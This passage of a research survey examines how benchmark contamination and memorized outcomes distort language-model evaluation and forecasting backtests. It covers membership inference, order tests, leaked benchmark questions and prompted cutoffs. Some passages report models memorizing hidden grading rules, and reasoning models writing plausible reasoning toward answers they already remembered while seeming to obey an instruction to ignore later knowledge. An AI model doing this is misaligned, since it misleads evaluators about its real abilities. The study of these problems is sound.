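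The tests also easily miss training texts that have been slightly edited. Duan and colleagues replaced 5% of the tokens in some training texts with similar ones, then set two of the tests to flag 10% of unseen texts. Those two tests flagged only 2% to 8% of the edited texts, a lower rate than for unseen texts.

A detector with an AUC near 0.6 is almost useless for cleaning a calibration record. Suppose a record has 200 questions and the model has seen 100 of them. If the detector's scores are normally distributed, a threshold that flags five of the unseen questions will flag about ten of the seen ones. Removing all 15 lowers the share of seen questions from 50% to 49%.

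Later work has mostly confirmed this. *LLM Dataset Inference* (2024) also found that Min-K% Prob distinguishes texts by time period rather than by whether the model has seen them. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes and Shumailov, 2025) examined whether the earlier tests had been too weak. It applied one of the strongest known tests, which requires training many reference models for comparison, to models of up to a billion parameters. The test did better than chance, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 in practical settings.

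Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024) argue in *Scaling Up Membership Inference* that membership inference tests do work when they combine evidence from many documents. Combining evidence this way could show that a model had seen a test set, but not which questions it remembers.

Choi, Khanov and colleagues (2025), in *How Contaminated Is Your Benchmark?*, also score whole datasets. They train the model further on the benchmark and measure how much its internal representations of the questions shift relative to one another, because seen questions should shift less. This requires access to the model's weights. Across three datasets, the score had an average correlation of 0.99 with the share of text the model had seen. An older score, which compares a text's probability with how much the text can be compressed, had a correlation of 0.97 on WikiMIA but −1.00 on a set of book excerpts, where it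 ranked the datasets backwards. Success on WikiMIA may again partly reflect the texts' dates. Researchers still use WikiMIA to test new scores, including *Gap-K%* (2026).

### The published order of the questions

A test set's questions usually appear online in a fixed order. If the order is arbitrary, a model that has never seen the file should have no preference for it. Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023), in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, turned this into a statistical test, which in its simplest form has three steps:

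1. Join the questions in their published order and compute the log probability of the whole sequence.
2. Shuffle the questions many times and compute the log probability of each shuffled sequence.
3. Calculate p = (1 + number of shuffles more probable than the published order) ÷ (1 + number of shuffles).

A small p-value means chance rarely produces such a strong preference for the published order. With 100 shuffles, p can't fall below about 0.01, so a second version of the test splits the file into, for example, 50 pieces. It compares the published order with the average shuffle within each piece, then checks whether the differences are reliably positive.

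This method has a known rate of false alarms, unlike most others. To measure how often it misses contamination, Oren and colleagues trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on data that included ten test sets. The method detected all seven sets that appeared ten times or more and none of the three that appeared once. In further trials, the detection threshold was about four copies.

The guarantee fails if the published order is not arbitrary, for example because the questions are numbered or sorted. Oren and colleagues suspected that at least 14 of MMLU's 57 files had a non-arbitrary order. The same problem may affect *MEGAVERSE* (2023), which ran the test on multilingual benchmarks and found contamination in every model it tried except one version of Google's Gemma. One of the flagged benchmarks, XQuAD, has several questions about each passage. If the file keeps those questions together, even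 a model that has never seen the file will assign its order a higher probability than a shuffled one.

The test also can't detect questions that appeared one at a time on scattered web pages in a model's training data. When Oren and colleagues applied it to four public models and eight benchmarks, they found little evidence of contamination. The clearest result was p = 0.001 for Mistral-7B on a set of easy science questions, which is borderline given how many combinations of model and benchmark they tested.

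### Reproducing missing text

Guided completion gives a model the start of a test question and asks for the rest. A close match with the original suggests that the model has memorized the question, but the method detects only strongly memorized text. Rewording the questions also makes it less effective. In *The Illusion of Reasoning*, Lan, Cao and colleagues (2026) gave the model Qwen2.5-Math the first 40% of school math problems from its own training data and drew 16 completions for each. At least one completion reached the right answer for 39.8% of the problems, but for only 17.6% after the researchers reworded them.

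A related test hides part of a multiple-choice question. Reddy and Karmakar masked one wrong option, told the model which option was correct, and asked for the hidden text. Six models reproduced it exactly 14.2% of the time on average, and matched at least half of its words 45.8% of the time. In a second task, they hid a long word in the question, and the models supplied it 47.4% of the time. Counting success on either task as a sign of memory, they flagged 72.5% of the questions, compared with 13.8% when they searched the web for the same questions.

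The higher figure is probably far too high as an estimate of memory. Reddy and Karmakar compared the models with random guessing, which would almost never produce the right word, but context makes many missing words easy to guess. Wrong options are often predictable too. After "1 only" and "2 only", the next is likely to be "both 1 and 2". The study needed to compare the models with one that had never seen the questions, but it didn't include one. DeepSeek-R1's results also look like the product of a technical fault. It never reproduced an option or word exactly, and in another part of the study it got only 29.2% of four-option questions right, barely better than guessing.

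#### Whole questions and answers

The evidence is much stronger when a model reproduces a question that was not in the prompt. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested four public base models for this on 20 benchmarks. Each prompt contained some solved examples and one test question. The researchers let the model keep writing after it answered, which base models tend to do by adding more questions in the same format. A benchmark question counted as leaked only if the model wrote out the whole question, any options or context, and the reference answer, differing only in capitalization and spacing.

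Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96.3% of HumanEval, a set of programming problems. It also reproduced 85.4% of the science questions in OpenBookQA and 80.1% of GSM8K, a set of school math problems. In one reply, it wrote out the next four HumanEval problems in their published order, including the original's misspelling "examble".

The researchers then calculated an "Anti-Hack" score, which marks every leaked question as wrong:

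| Base model | HumanEval problems leaked | Average score, 20 benchmarks | Anti-Hack score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.1% | 77.95 | 76.48 |
| Hy3-preview | 6.7% | 79.86 | 78.55 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 73.8% | 80.01 | 75.03 |
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 96.3% | 85.17 | 68.55 |

ERNIE drops from first place to last when scores are adjusted for leaked questions. But the adjustment assumes that a model would have failed every leaked question if it had not seen it, which exaggerates the effect of memory. On GSM8K, ERNIE's score falls from 91.2% to 17.2%. Since 80.1% of the questions leaked, the highest possible adjusted score was 19.9%. ERNIE got about 86% of the other questions right, compared with 92% of the leaked ones. This six-point difference is a better estimate of what memory added, though it may be too small, because the model may have seen questions that it didn't write out.

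Even an exact match may not show that a model has seen the question. The sentences in WinoGrande, a test of pronoun resolution, come in nearly identical pairs, so a model can produce one from the other. This may explain why all four models appeared to leak 13–14% of the test.

The study also checked whether a finished agent, Kimi-K3.1-Pro, had memorized hidden grading rules. While solving 9 of 63 tasks, the agent stated rules that appeared only in the hidden tests, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor. The researchers had the agent list its instructions for a task on harmony in the style of Bach, and it included the four vocal ranges that the hidden tests check. Music textbooks also give vocal ranges for this style, so this is weaker evidence of memorization than a reproduced typo.

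### Changed questions and cut-off reasoning

If a model relies on remembered wording, its accuracy should fall when someone rewords the question. Reddy and Karmakar had GPT-4o paraphrase 100 MMLU questions and also rewrite them to describe people and things instead of naming them. The six models tested averaged 61.5% accuracy on the originals, 56.4% on the paraphrases, and 54.5% on the indirect descriptions. But these drops could have other causes, because indirect descriptions add a step to the problem and a paraphrase can introduce errors. GPT-4o did better on its own paraphrases (67.7%) than on the originals (58.8%).

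A drop in accuracy on paraphrased questions may only mean that the paraphrases are harder, a problem that Kale and Nadadur's altered tasks also had. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports that small changes to 89 coding tasks lowered two agents' success rates by 13.3 and 15.8 percentage points, but the changed tasks may also have been harder. If accuracy doesn't drop, the model may still have seen the original question, because a model that remembers the fact, and not just the wording, can answer the paraphrase too.

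Lan and colleagues designed a better-controlled test that compares a model's performance on original math problems and altered versions. One original problem describes a 12-inch stack of six books with 80 pages to the inch, which makes 160 pages per book. The altered version has a 15-inch stack of five notebooks with 90 pages to the inch, so the answer is 270. The researchers make the model answer immediately, either by starting its reply with "The final answer is" or by telling it to give only the answer. A model that has to calculate should do equally badly on both versions, while one that remembers the answers will do better on the originals.

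Without reasoning, Qwen2.5-Math correctly answered 49.3% of a set of competition problems that was in its training data, 43.1% of paraphrases with the same numbers, and 31.3% of altered versions. On problems published after its training cutoff, it correctly answered 23.3% of the originals and 22.2% of the altered versions. When the models could reason as usual, they did about equally well on original and altered problems, which suggests that the two were equally hard. It also shows that an ordinary accuracy comparison can miss memorization when models are allowed to reason.

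The researchers convert the p-value for the difference into a "contamination confidence" between 0.5 and 1:

contamination confidence = B ÷ (B + 1), where B = 1 ÷ (−e × p × ln p) for p below 1/e

B is an upper bound on the strength of the evidence, and the formula assumes that contamination was as likely as not beforehand. A p-value of 0.05 gives 0.71, which is the highest probability of contamination that the result could support, not an estimate of that probability. The altered problems also depend on numbers, so the method doesn't transfer easily to questions about facts or future events.

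Another way to detect memorization is to look for peaked outputs, meaning that a model gives nearly the same reply each time it is asked a question. Lan and colleagues object that some modern training methods reward varied reasoning, which can hide memorization, and that the strict syntax of computer code makes replies similar even without memorization. The method also causes a problem for calibration tests, because consistency across repeated replies is a standard measure of confidence. Removing questions with consistent replies would therefore remove the model's most confident answers, whether or not it had memorized them.

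### Tests for remembered outcomes

A model's training data can include the outcome of an event without including the forecasting question, so a backtest needs a different kind of check. Economists call the resulting error lookahead bias. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2025) tests for it by giving a model a company's name, its stock ticker and a date, and asking whether the share price went up or down that day. The model must reply "up", "down" or "unknown". The paper's measure, Lookahead Propensity, is the sum of the probabilities the model assigns to "up" and "down".

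The test used Llama-3.3-70B, whose reported training cutoff is December 2023. For Kodak on July 29, 2020, the model gave "up" a probability of about 0.9999. The share price had jumped by as much as 318% that day after news of a government loan to make drug ingredients. In the period before the cutoff, the measure was at least 0.95 for about 23% of company-days, while for 42% nearly all the probability was on "unknown". For the 7,806 queries about 2024, the measure never exceeded 0.0001.

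This shows when the model thinks it remembers something, but not whether the memory affects its forecasts. Gao and colleagues therefore had the model judge from 91,357 news headlines whether each was good or bad for the share price, and fitted a regression:

outcome = β₁ × forecast + β₂ × propensity + β₃ × (forecast × propensity) + error

The estimated β₃ was positive, which means that the forecasts were more predictive where the model's answers indicated more recall. An increase of one standard deviation in the propensity strengthened the link between forecast and return by about 32%. The interaction was not significant for 2024.

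Gao and colleagues say that the test can detect a bias but not measure its size. The result may also have a cause other than bias, because the propensity was highest in 2020, when heavy news coverage and large price moves were common, and headlines may be more informative on days with both. The 2024 comparison doesn't rule this out, because the propensity was almost zero throughout and no longer differed between busy and quiet days.

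Eliseev and Seleznev (2026), in *Fake Date Tests*, check whether changing only the date in a prompt changes a model's forecast. One of their prompts sets the date at May 15, 2005, and gives US interest rates, growth and inflation at that time. It tells the model to use no other knowledge from after May 2002 and asks for the interest rate a year ahead. A second prompt keeps the same figures and instruction but moves the date to February 2030. If the model follows the instruction, the two sets of forecasts should be similar.

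A second test moves the limit on knowledge from May 2002 to May 2005, the date of the real forecast. A difference between the forecasts may then come from leakage or from legitimate background knowledge about 2005, which the model lacks for 2030. The researchers drew 100 forecasts per prompt for each of 80 dates and compared the distributions. All three models, Kimi-K2, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3.1, failed both tests.

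A model could fail this test for reasons other than leakage. It might treat February differently from May, or associate 2030 with science fiction. To check for such effects, Eliseev and Seleznev set the knowledge limit near the models' release dates and varied the forecast date up to 2035. The forecasts mostly changed less than they did between real and fake dates, which supports leakage as the main explanation. A model could also pass despite leakage, because the same later knowledge could influence both forecasts.

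### Central-bank documents and the wrong baseline

Arunkumar and colleagues showed that asking a model about outcomes by date can be a poor measure of its memory, because the assumption that a model that knows nothing will score an AUC of 0.5 can be badly wrong. Their study covers 429 FOMC documents from 2000 to 2026 (221 statements and 208 sets of minutes) and includes questions that give a model only a date.

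The main question was whether US economic growth in a given quarter, as first reported, was above or below 2% a year. The AUC here is the probability that the model leans more towards "above" for a randomly chosen strong quarter than for a randomly chosen weak one. For comparison, the researchers used ChronoGPT, a family of small models that each trained only on text up to the end of a certain year. Their memory-free reader answered each question with the version from the end of the previous year. These are the results on 100 quarters from 2000 to 2024:

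| Model | AUC |
|---|---|
| Simple rule based on earlier growth | 0.45 |
| ChronoGPT, memory-free reader | 0.48 |
| ChronoGPT, text up to 2011 | 0.64 |
| ChronoGPT, text up to 2024 | 0.64 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.66 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.76 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.78 |
| Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B | 0.79 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.83 |

The training data for the 2011 version of ChronoGPT could have included only 47 of the 100 outcomes, but the model scored an AUC of about 0.6 on the other 53. The 2015 version scored 0.66 on the 37 quarters after its cutoff. A model can score above chance without having memorized any outcomes if its general associations with certain years happen to match periods of strong or weak growth. Chance is therefore the wrong baseline, and an AUC of 0.64 is not by itself evidence of memory.

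For a second question, the researchers gave the dates of 74 changes in interest rates and asked whether the committee had raised or lowered them. The modern models scored 0.64 to 0.95. The researchers drew no conclusion about whether the models remembered the outcomes, because a memory-free reader from another model family scored 0.79 on the 31 changes it covered.

On the growth question, all of the seven modern models except Qwen2.5-1.5B beat the memory-free reader after a correction for multiple comparisons. This is good evidence that those six remember which years had strong growth, though there were too few quarters to show whether they remember individual quarters. It is less clear that they remember more than a small model trained on the same years, since none of the seven reliably beat the 2024 version of ChronoGPT after the same correction.

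The corpus search had shown which documents OLMo-2 was likely to have read, so the documents could also be used to test Min-K% Prob. Among documents of the same type and year, its AUC for separating those found in the corpus from those not found was 0.54, which is indistinguishable from chance. It separated statements from minutes well, with an AUC of 0.83, which could easily be mistaken for success at detecting membership because the search found nearly all the older statements but only about a third of the older minutes.

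The researchers also checked whether memory improved real-time estimates of economic growth based on the documents. The typical errors of models that could have known the outcomes ranged from 0.9% larger to 3.4% smaller than the memory-free reader's. With only 50 quarters of data, the comparison could reliably detect only improvements of about 9% to 13% or more, so it can't rule out a useful contribution from memory.

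### What a positive or negative result means for calibration

None of these tests measures how memory changes a model's confidence. A positive result shows that a model has probably seen a question or outcome, but not whether its calibration on new questions is better or worse than its test results suggest. Finding out requires measuring confidence and accuracy separately for remembered and new questions. The ordering test and the cut-off reasoning test can't separate the questions this way because they assess a whole dataset at once.

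A model may have seen a test even when detection methods find no sign of it. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base didn't write out any OpenBookQA questions in full from the prompts it was given, but it may still have seen them. The OLMo-2 search covered only the first stage of the model's pretraining. *Does Data Contamination Detection Work (Well) for LLMs?* (2024) reviewed 50 papers on detection and showed that some of the methods' unverified assumptions can be wrong.

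Negative results are more useful when researchers have measured what their test would miss. Oren and colleagues had planted known numbers of copies of test sets in a model's training data, so they could conclude that most of the test sets they checked probably did not appear more than two to ten times in the training data of the public models they examined. Each of those sets may still have appeared once, or a model may have learned the answers from other pages.

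## Telling a model to forget, and training models on older text only

A backtest avoids the wait for new outcomes, but it rules out memorized answers only if the events were settled after the model's training cutoff. The newest models have the fewest such events. Comparing several models on the same questions leaves even fewer, because every event must have been settled after the latest of their cutoffs. Test sets also become outdated. *Hindcast* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2026) points out that events that were in the future for last year's models are in this year's training data.

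Researchers have tried two ways to keep old questions usable. One is to tell a model to answer as if it were an earlier date, which is easy but doesn't reliably stop the model from using information from after that date. The other is to train a new model only on text from before that date. This keeps out later information, apart from accidental leaks, but has so far produced only weak models.

### Instructed ignorance

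*Simulated Ignorance Fails* tested telling models to forget on nine models, using yes-or-no questions from Metaculus forecasting tournaments. Of these, 201 had resolved before the models' earliest training cutoff (April 2024), so every model could have read the outcomes. Another 276 resolved after the latest cutoff (January 2025), so no model could have read them. These add up to 477 questions, though the paper also gives the total as 470.

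The models forecast each question under four conditions: with or without an instruction to use only knowledge from before January 1, 2023, and with or without step-by-step reasoning. The researchers argued that if the instruction worked, models should do equally well on both sets of questions.

Without the instruction to forget, the average Brier score was about 0.13 better on the earlier questions. The instruction closed 48% of this gap, leaving about 0.07. It closed 91% of the gap on business questions but only 33% on geopolitical ones, perhaps because models have read far more about elections and wars than about company figures. Adding step-by-step reasoning to the instruction changed little.

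When models were given the instruction and asked to reason, an automated check found no reference to later events in 98.8% of replies from the three models trained specifically to reason, and in 98.2% of replies from the other six. Yet when given the instruction and asked for a direct answer, the reasoning models benefited more from what they were supposed to ignore, with a gap of 0.086 compared with 0.064 for the others. The researchers suspect that training has taught these models to write acceptable reasoning towards an answer they already have. Size may also be a cause, since *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) notes that larger models memorize more. The reasoning group contained GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, while the other group included a model with only 20 billion parameters.

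Sometimes a model's answer clearly uses knowledge of later events. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a 100% chance that a new country would join NATO in 2023, and wrote that the Turkish and Hungarian parliaments had already ratified. More often, it is impossible to tell whether memory affected the answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro reasoned that a rough starting point for the chance of a lasting ceasefire between Russia and Ukraine by January 2024 might be 10–20%, then answered 4%. Memory may have lowered the figure, but a forecaster who knew nothing of 2023 could also have said 4%.

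#### How much of the gap is memory?

The remaining 52% of the gap probably overstates how far the instruction failed. A model that followed the instruction perfectly would be forecasting from the end of 2022. The earlier questions all resolved within about 16 months of that date, and the later ones more than two years after it. Events further away are usually harder to forecast, so even that model should do somewhat worse on the later set. Human forecasters found the two sets about equally hard, but this doesn't rule out such an effect, because they made their forecasts in the first two weeks after each question opened, not at the end of 2022.

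A second check compared two models on the same questions, all from the last quarter of 2024. GPT-5.1, with a cutoff of September 2024, had a Brier score of 0.204. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose cutoff the paper gives as both December 2024 and January 2025, had a better score of 0.136. On questions after both cutoffs, DeepSeek scored 0.23 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.21, so DeepSeek wasn't simply the better forecaster. The researchers concluded that DeepSeek had seen the outcomes.

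That is likely for some of the questions, but DeepSeek also had more recent background knowledge. A model trained on news from October and November can forecast a December event better even if it never saw the result, and comparing scores before and after a cutoff can't separate that advantage from memory of the result. Using that news would still break the instruction to ignore everything after 2022. So the check is good evidence that the instruction failed, but weaker evidence that models remembered the outcomes.

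Each model's score also got worse around its own cutoff, by about 0.13 for GPT-5.1 and 0.17 for DeepSeek. A sudden drop would suggest remembered outcomes, since background knowledge should go stale gradually. But the scores are quarterly, so they can't distinguish a sudden drop from a decline over a few months.

One of the paper's examples also casts some doubt on whether the questions were sorted correctly. The paper lists the question of whether Israel and Lebanon would reach a ceasefire by January 1, 2025 as one whose outcome Gemini 2.5 Pro could not have known. But the ceasefire happened before that deadline, and the model's stated cutoff is January 2025.

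### Where prompting does work

Instructions work better when a question asks directly about the thing to be forgotten. *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) tested this with three sets of questions:

- **Factual (675 questions).** The answer changed because of a known event, such as who the US president is. Told that its knowledge ends in 2022, a model should name Joe Biden.
- **Semantic (303 questions).** A word gained a new meaning. With a cutoff around 2010, "TikTok" should mean the sound of a clock.
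- **Counterfactual (689 questions).** A later event changed the answer, but the question doesn't mention that event. With a cutoff of 2018, a model should expect the Tokyo Olympics in 2020, because it shouldn't know about the pandemic that delayed them to 2021.

The researchers gave DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-4o two versions of a cutoff instruction. On average, the instruction worked on 82.5% of the factual questions, 70.0% of the semantic ones and 19.2% of the counterfactual ones. For factual and counterfactual questions, it counted as working if the model changed its answer. The standard for semantic questions was lenient, since the definition only had to move closer to the old meaning.

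Even the factual result doesn't show forgetting. A model can name the president as of 2022 by recalling who held office then. To do that, it needs to know that the office has since changed hands, or at least when Biden's term began. A prompted cutoff is therefore useful for getting an answer that was true at an earlier date. Forecasting is closer to the counterfactual questions, where knowledge of later events affects the answer even though the question doesn't ask about those events.

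The counterfactual figure may be low partly because of how the earlier study counted failures. A model that already expected the Olympics in 2020 could not change its answer, so it counted as a failure. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (Asai, Lin and colleagues, 2026) kept only the questions that all the tested models answered correctly without a cutoff. One of the same instructions changed GPT-4o's answer on 57% of these questions, compared with 14% in the earlier study.

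Asai and colleagues also improved the instruction by having the model restate its cutoff in a sentence and then recall a relevant fact with its year before answering. The share of counterfactual questions on which GPT-4o chose the correct answer for the earlier date rose from 50.5% to 66.4%. Ordinary step-by-step reasoning lowered the share to 25.1%, possibly because it led the model to bring up later events.

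In their second test, they asked whether each of 900 historical events had ever occurred, with a cutoff date as much as nine years before the event. The improved prompt raised Llama 3.3 70B's success rate from 72.0% to 89.5%. But the correct answer under every cutoff was "no", so a prompt that merely made the model more likely to answer "no" would also score well.

The reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3 succeeded on about 70% and 50% of the counterfactual questions in the 2025 study, compared with 13–20% for DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o. Yet reasoning models had the larger gaps on the Metaculus questions. These results don't conflict, because the tasks differ. A model can pass the Olympics question by identifying the pandemic and deliberately leaving it out, which works when there is an obvious answer that everyone would have given beforehand. A forecasting question usually has no such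 answer, and the model has to produce the probability it would have given without knowing the outcome.

### Why a worse score would not prove forgetting

Telling a model to ignore what it knows can have little effect. Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025), in *The Memorization Problem*, found that GPT-4o could recall the exact level of the S&P 500 stock index on some dates, and US unemployment to a tenth of a percentage point. They then told it to ignore everything after 2010 and asked whether economic growth in various quarters would exceed 2.5%. It was right 97.6% of the time for quarters before 2010, 98.0% for quarters between then and its real cutoff in October 2023, and 40% for quarters after that. The 40% figure can rest on only a few quarters, but nobody forecasts growth with 98% accuracy.

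Suppose the instruction had lowered the score to 60%. Lopez-Lira and colleagues argue that this would have shown nothing either, because the model might be playing the part of a worse forecaster. Their argument compares two sets of parameters:

wanted forecast = f(question; parameters trained on text up to date t)

observed forecast = f(question + instruction; parameters trained on all text)

Telling a model to forget later information changes only its input. The information is still in the parameters, so a forecast could come from skill, from memory, or from suppressed memory. We can't tell from the outputs alone what a model that never saw the information would have forecast. Further training meant to make a model forget has the same problem, since it may only teach the model not to output the information.

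Role-playing is especially damaging for calibration. If a model has memorized that growth was high but states 75% because an economist in 2010 would have been unsure, the figure is a guess about the economist's uncertainty. The answers it gives at 75% confidence might be right 98% of the time, which would make it look badly underconfident. On new questions it has no memorized outcome to conceal, so it may arrive at its percentages differently.

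Removing names and dates from the input doesn't solve the problem reliably. Lopez-Lira and colleagues gave GPT-4o a transcript of a company's earnings call with the company, places, dates and numbers all masked. It correctly identified the company as the furniture maker Ethan Allen and the period as the first quarter of 2018. It also identified the company in every masked call tested from Apple, Meta and Microsoft. Those three are very prominent, so masking may work better for obscure companies, but a failure to name the company doesn't prove that the model remembers nothing useful about the period.

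Some tasks don't need these precautions. Extracting a company's name from an old article gives the same result whether or not the model has information about later events. That information may affect a judgment of whether a 2007 article about housing is optimistic, because a model trained on accounts of the 2008 crash could interpret the article's wording as ominous.

### Models with a real cutoff

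The alternative is to train a model that never reads later text. StoriesLM, an early series, starts with news from 1900 and continues training on one more year of news at a time. Time Machine GPT is another series of models with different cutoff dates. Arunkumar and colleagues describe ChronoGPT as having about 1.55 billion parameters and a version for the end of every year from 1999 to 2024, and DatedGPT as twelve models of 1.3 billion parameters each, with yearly cutoffs from 2013 to 2024.

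Kelly, Schwab and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models*, built a larger series, with up to 4 billion parameters. Their method has three main steps:

1. Sort a large collection of web text by date, beginning with 2013.
2. Train one model on the text in that order, and save a copy at the end of each year.
3. Train the copies to follow instructions, using examples from which references to events after the cutoff have been filtered out.

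The order in the second step saves money, because one long training run produces all the yearly models. But it also gives the 2015 model less training than the 2024 model. If the 2024 model forecasts better, the reason could be its extra training rather than its more recent knowledge.

#### Checking for leaks

A model trained only on text from before a cutoff date can still learn about later events by accident, because an archive may record the wrong publication date or an old book may come with a modern introduction. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) checked ChronoGPT for such leaks by asking it who won five US presidential elections. Versions trained only on text from before each election got all five wrong. For 2000, 2008 and 2024 they named the sitting president, and for 2020 the output was the fragment "elect2019:". These wrong answers suggest that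 the results hadn't leaked into the training text, though five questions can't rule out subtler leaks. They also show how limited the models are as forecasters, since none of the three presidents they named was his party's candidate in that election.

Leaks of later information are harder to avoid when the training text is older. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. The researchers filtered out documents with anachronistic phrases, but an earlier 7-billion-parameter version could name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and list laws he had signed. The 13-billion-parameter version can still give some details of the Second World War and the division of Germany.

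Assistant training can also introduce modern influences. Levine and colleagues wrote their first examples from old etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias, but then used two current Claude models, one to rate Talkie's answers and the other to hold practice conversations with it. After this training, the smaller version of Talkie wrote in bulleted lists.

#### What these models can test

Dated models are most useful when compared with models that differ mainly in training period. They can provide a memory-free baseline, as ChronoGPT did for questions that gave a model only a date. They can also show whether a result holds without later knowledge. Kelly and colleagues used their dated models to turn news into numerical representations, then used these to choose stock portfolios. The portfolios made money in the test period and did nearly as well as portfolios based on models trained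 on later text, so memory of later events was not the main source of the returns.

DatedGPT allows the opposite comparison, between models in the same family that were and weren't trained on text about the period being forecast. Arunkumar and colleagues report that, in predicting stock returns, the models with later training text had an advantage of 26.4 basis points (0.264 percentage points) per standard deviation of the forecast.

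Models trained only on old text can test whether such training makes a model's probabilities fit an earlier period better. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much probability models gave to genuine passages from 1831–1930 compared with false or anachronistic alternatives. Talkie, trained on historical text, had the best Brier score, 0.157, while a model with the same design trained on the modern web scored 0.163. On fill-in-the-blank questions, Talkie chose the genuine text 39.5% of the time and the modern model 18.2%. But when models had to write their own answers, those trained only on historical text could not compete with commercial models. The Brier score here measures how well a model judges which text belongs to a period, not whether its forecasts of events come true.

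### Why a small dated model can't stand in for a frontier model

It would be convenient to measure a dated model's calibration on thousands of past events and assume that a leading model without memories of them would be about as well calibrated. The dated models are too weak for this. These are their average scores on seven standard tests of common sense and language understanding, where guessing would get about 36%:

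| Model | Parameters | Date limit on training text | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChronoGPT | 1.55 billion | End of 2024 | 48.9% |
| Kelly and colleagues, smaller model | 1.5 billion | End of 2024 | 53.8% |
| Kelly and colleagues, larger model | 4 billion | End of 2024 | 58.1% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 1 billion | None | 58.5% |
| LLaMA-7B | 7 billion | None | 66.1% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 4 billion | None | 69.2% |

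Kelly and colleagues conclude that a model loses "very little" performance by avoiding later text. On some tests their larger model comes close to Gemma-3-4B, but on average it only matches a Gemma model a quarter of its size. All three dated models in the table are the 2024 versions, which have had the most training. The comparison therefore doesn't show how good a 2015 version would be, and a backtest would need the older versions.

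A dated model's calibration doesn't carry over to a frontier model, because their abilities differ too much. Kadavath, Nakkiran and their colleagues found that calibration can change with model size, assistant training and step-by-step reasoning. A frontier model is much larger than any dated model, has had far more assistant training, and usually reasons before it forecasts. Even asking both models for their confidence in the same way is difficult. The larger model from Kelly and colleagues averaged only 31.3% on a test of simple, checkable instructions, such as length limits and required words, so a percentage it wrote on request might mean very little.

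A weak model can also be well calibrated without being informative, like the forecaster who gave every cardinal a 1% chance. If it never makes a 90% forecast, its record gives no evidence of how often a frontier model's 90% forecasts come true.

Researchers also cannot measure how much memorization distorts a small model's calibration and subtract the same amount from a large model's, because the large model will have memorized more of the outcomes. Llama 3.1 405B, one of the models in the 2025 study of prompted cutoffs, has about 100 times as many parameters as the larger model from Kelly and colleagues.

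A frontier-sized model with an old cutoff would avoid these problems, but it would need its own very expensive training run, and much less text exists for early dates. The web collection that Kelly and colleagues drew on contains 15 trillion tokens, nearly 60 times as many as Talkie's training text. Much of Talkie's text also comes from scans full of errors. In controlled experiments, Levine and colleagues found that training on raw scans gave 30% of the performance of training on human transcriptions with the same computing power. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to 70%. They estimated in April 2026 that they could collect over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT of 2022.

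## Estimating how much remembered outcomes improve a score

Researchers usually check a backtest for leakage by comparing a model's scores on questions that resolved before and after its training cutoff. If the model did better on the earlier questions, it may have remembered some of the outcomes. In *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) tried this kind of check on questions whose outcomes the models could not have remembered, and four of five leading models still failed it.

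The questions came from ForecastBench, a live forecasting benchmark, and all had a crowd forecast. For each model, the researchers kept only questions that resolved at least 30 days after its published cutoff. They gave the model the question and its resolution date but no news, and scored its forecast against the crowd's:

score = (crowd forecast − outcome)² − (model's forecast − outcome)²

A positive score means the model beat the crowd. The researchers then split each model's questions into an earlier and a later half. GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi-K2.6 and GPT-5.5 scored 0.044 to 0.061 better on the earlier half, and all four differences were statistically significant.

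The likely reason is that the models' knowledge became outdated, while the crowd always had current news. The fifth model, MiniMax-M3, had the latest cutoff and therefore the shortest span of questions. When the researchers restricted all five models to that span (March to July 2026), the gaps shrank to between 0.001 and 0.017, and none was significant. The mix of questions may also have changed over the longer spans, which would distort the check in the same way.

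### Skill, recency and leakage

Zhang and Stadie divide what goes into a backtest score into three parts. Skill is the ability to forecast from legitimate information. Recency is the advantage of having fresher background knowledge about events near the cutoff. Leakage is information about the outcome itself. In terms of the Brier score, where lower is better:

measured score = honest score − gain from leakage

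The honest score is what the model would have got from legitimate knowledge alone, so it reflects both skill and recency. The measured score equals the honest score after the cutoff, because there is no leakage. Before the cutoff, we see only the honest score minus the gain from leakage, so a measured score of 0.11 could mean an honest 0.11 with no leakage, or an honest 0.24 with a gain of 0.13.

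Zhang and Stadie prove that forecasts and outcomes alone can't separate the effect of leakage from the effect of recency. They assume that leakage never makes the average score worse and that it stops at the cutoff, but they allow recency to affect scores in any way. The average gain from leakage on questions from before the cutoff can then be anything from zero to 1 minus the measured Brier score. If the measured score is 0.11, every gain from 0 to 0.89 fits the data equally well. Adding questions makes the estimate of the measured score more precise, but it doesn't narrow this range, because nobody observes the score without leakage on those questions either.

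The top of the interval is unrealistic because it requires the honest model to be certain and wrong every time. If we assume that it would do no worse than answering 50% to everything, which scores 0.25, the interval shrinks to between 0 and 0.14. This assumption can also fail. *LEAF* (Tan, Parmar and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of forecasting with news, also tested 16 models on prediction-market questions without news, and their average Brier scores ranged from about 0.40 to 0.63.

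The theorem also means that equal scores before and after the cutoff don't show that a backtest is free of leakage. The earlier questions may have been harder for the model, with leakage offsetting the added difficulty.

### What reported gaps can show

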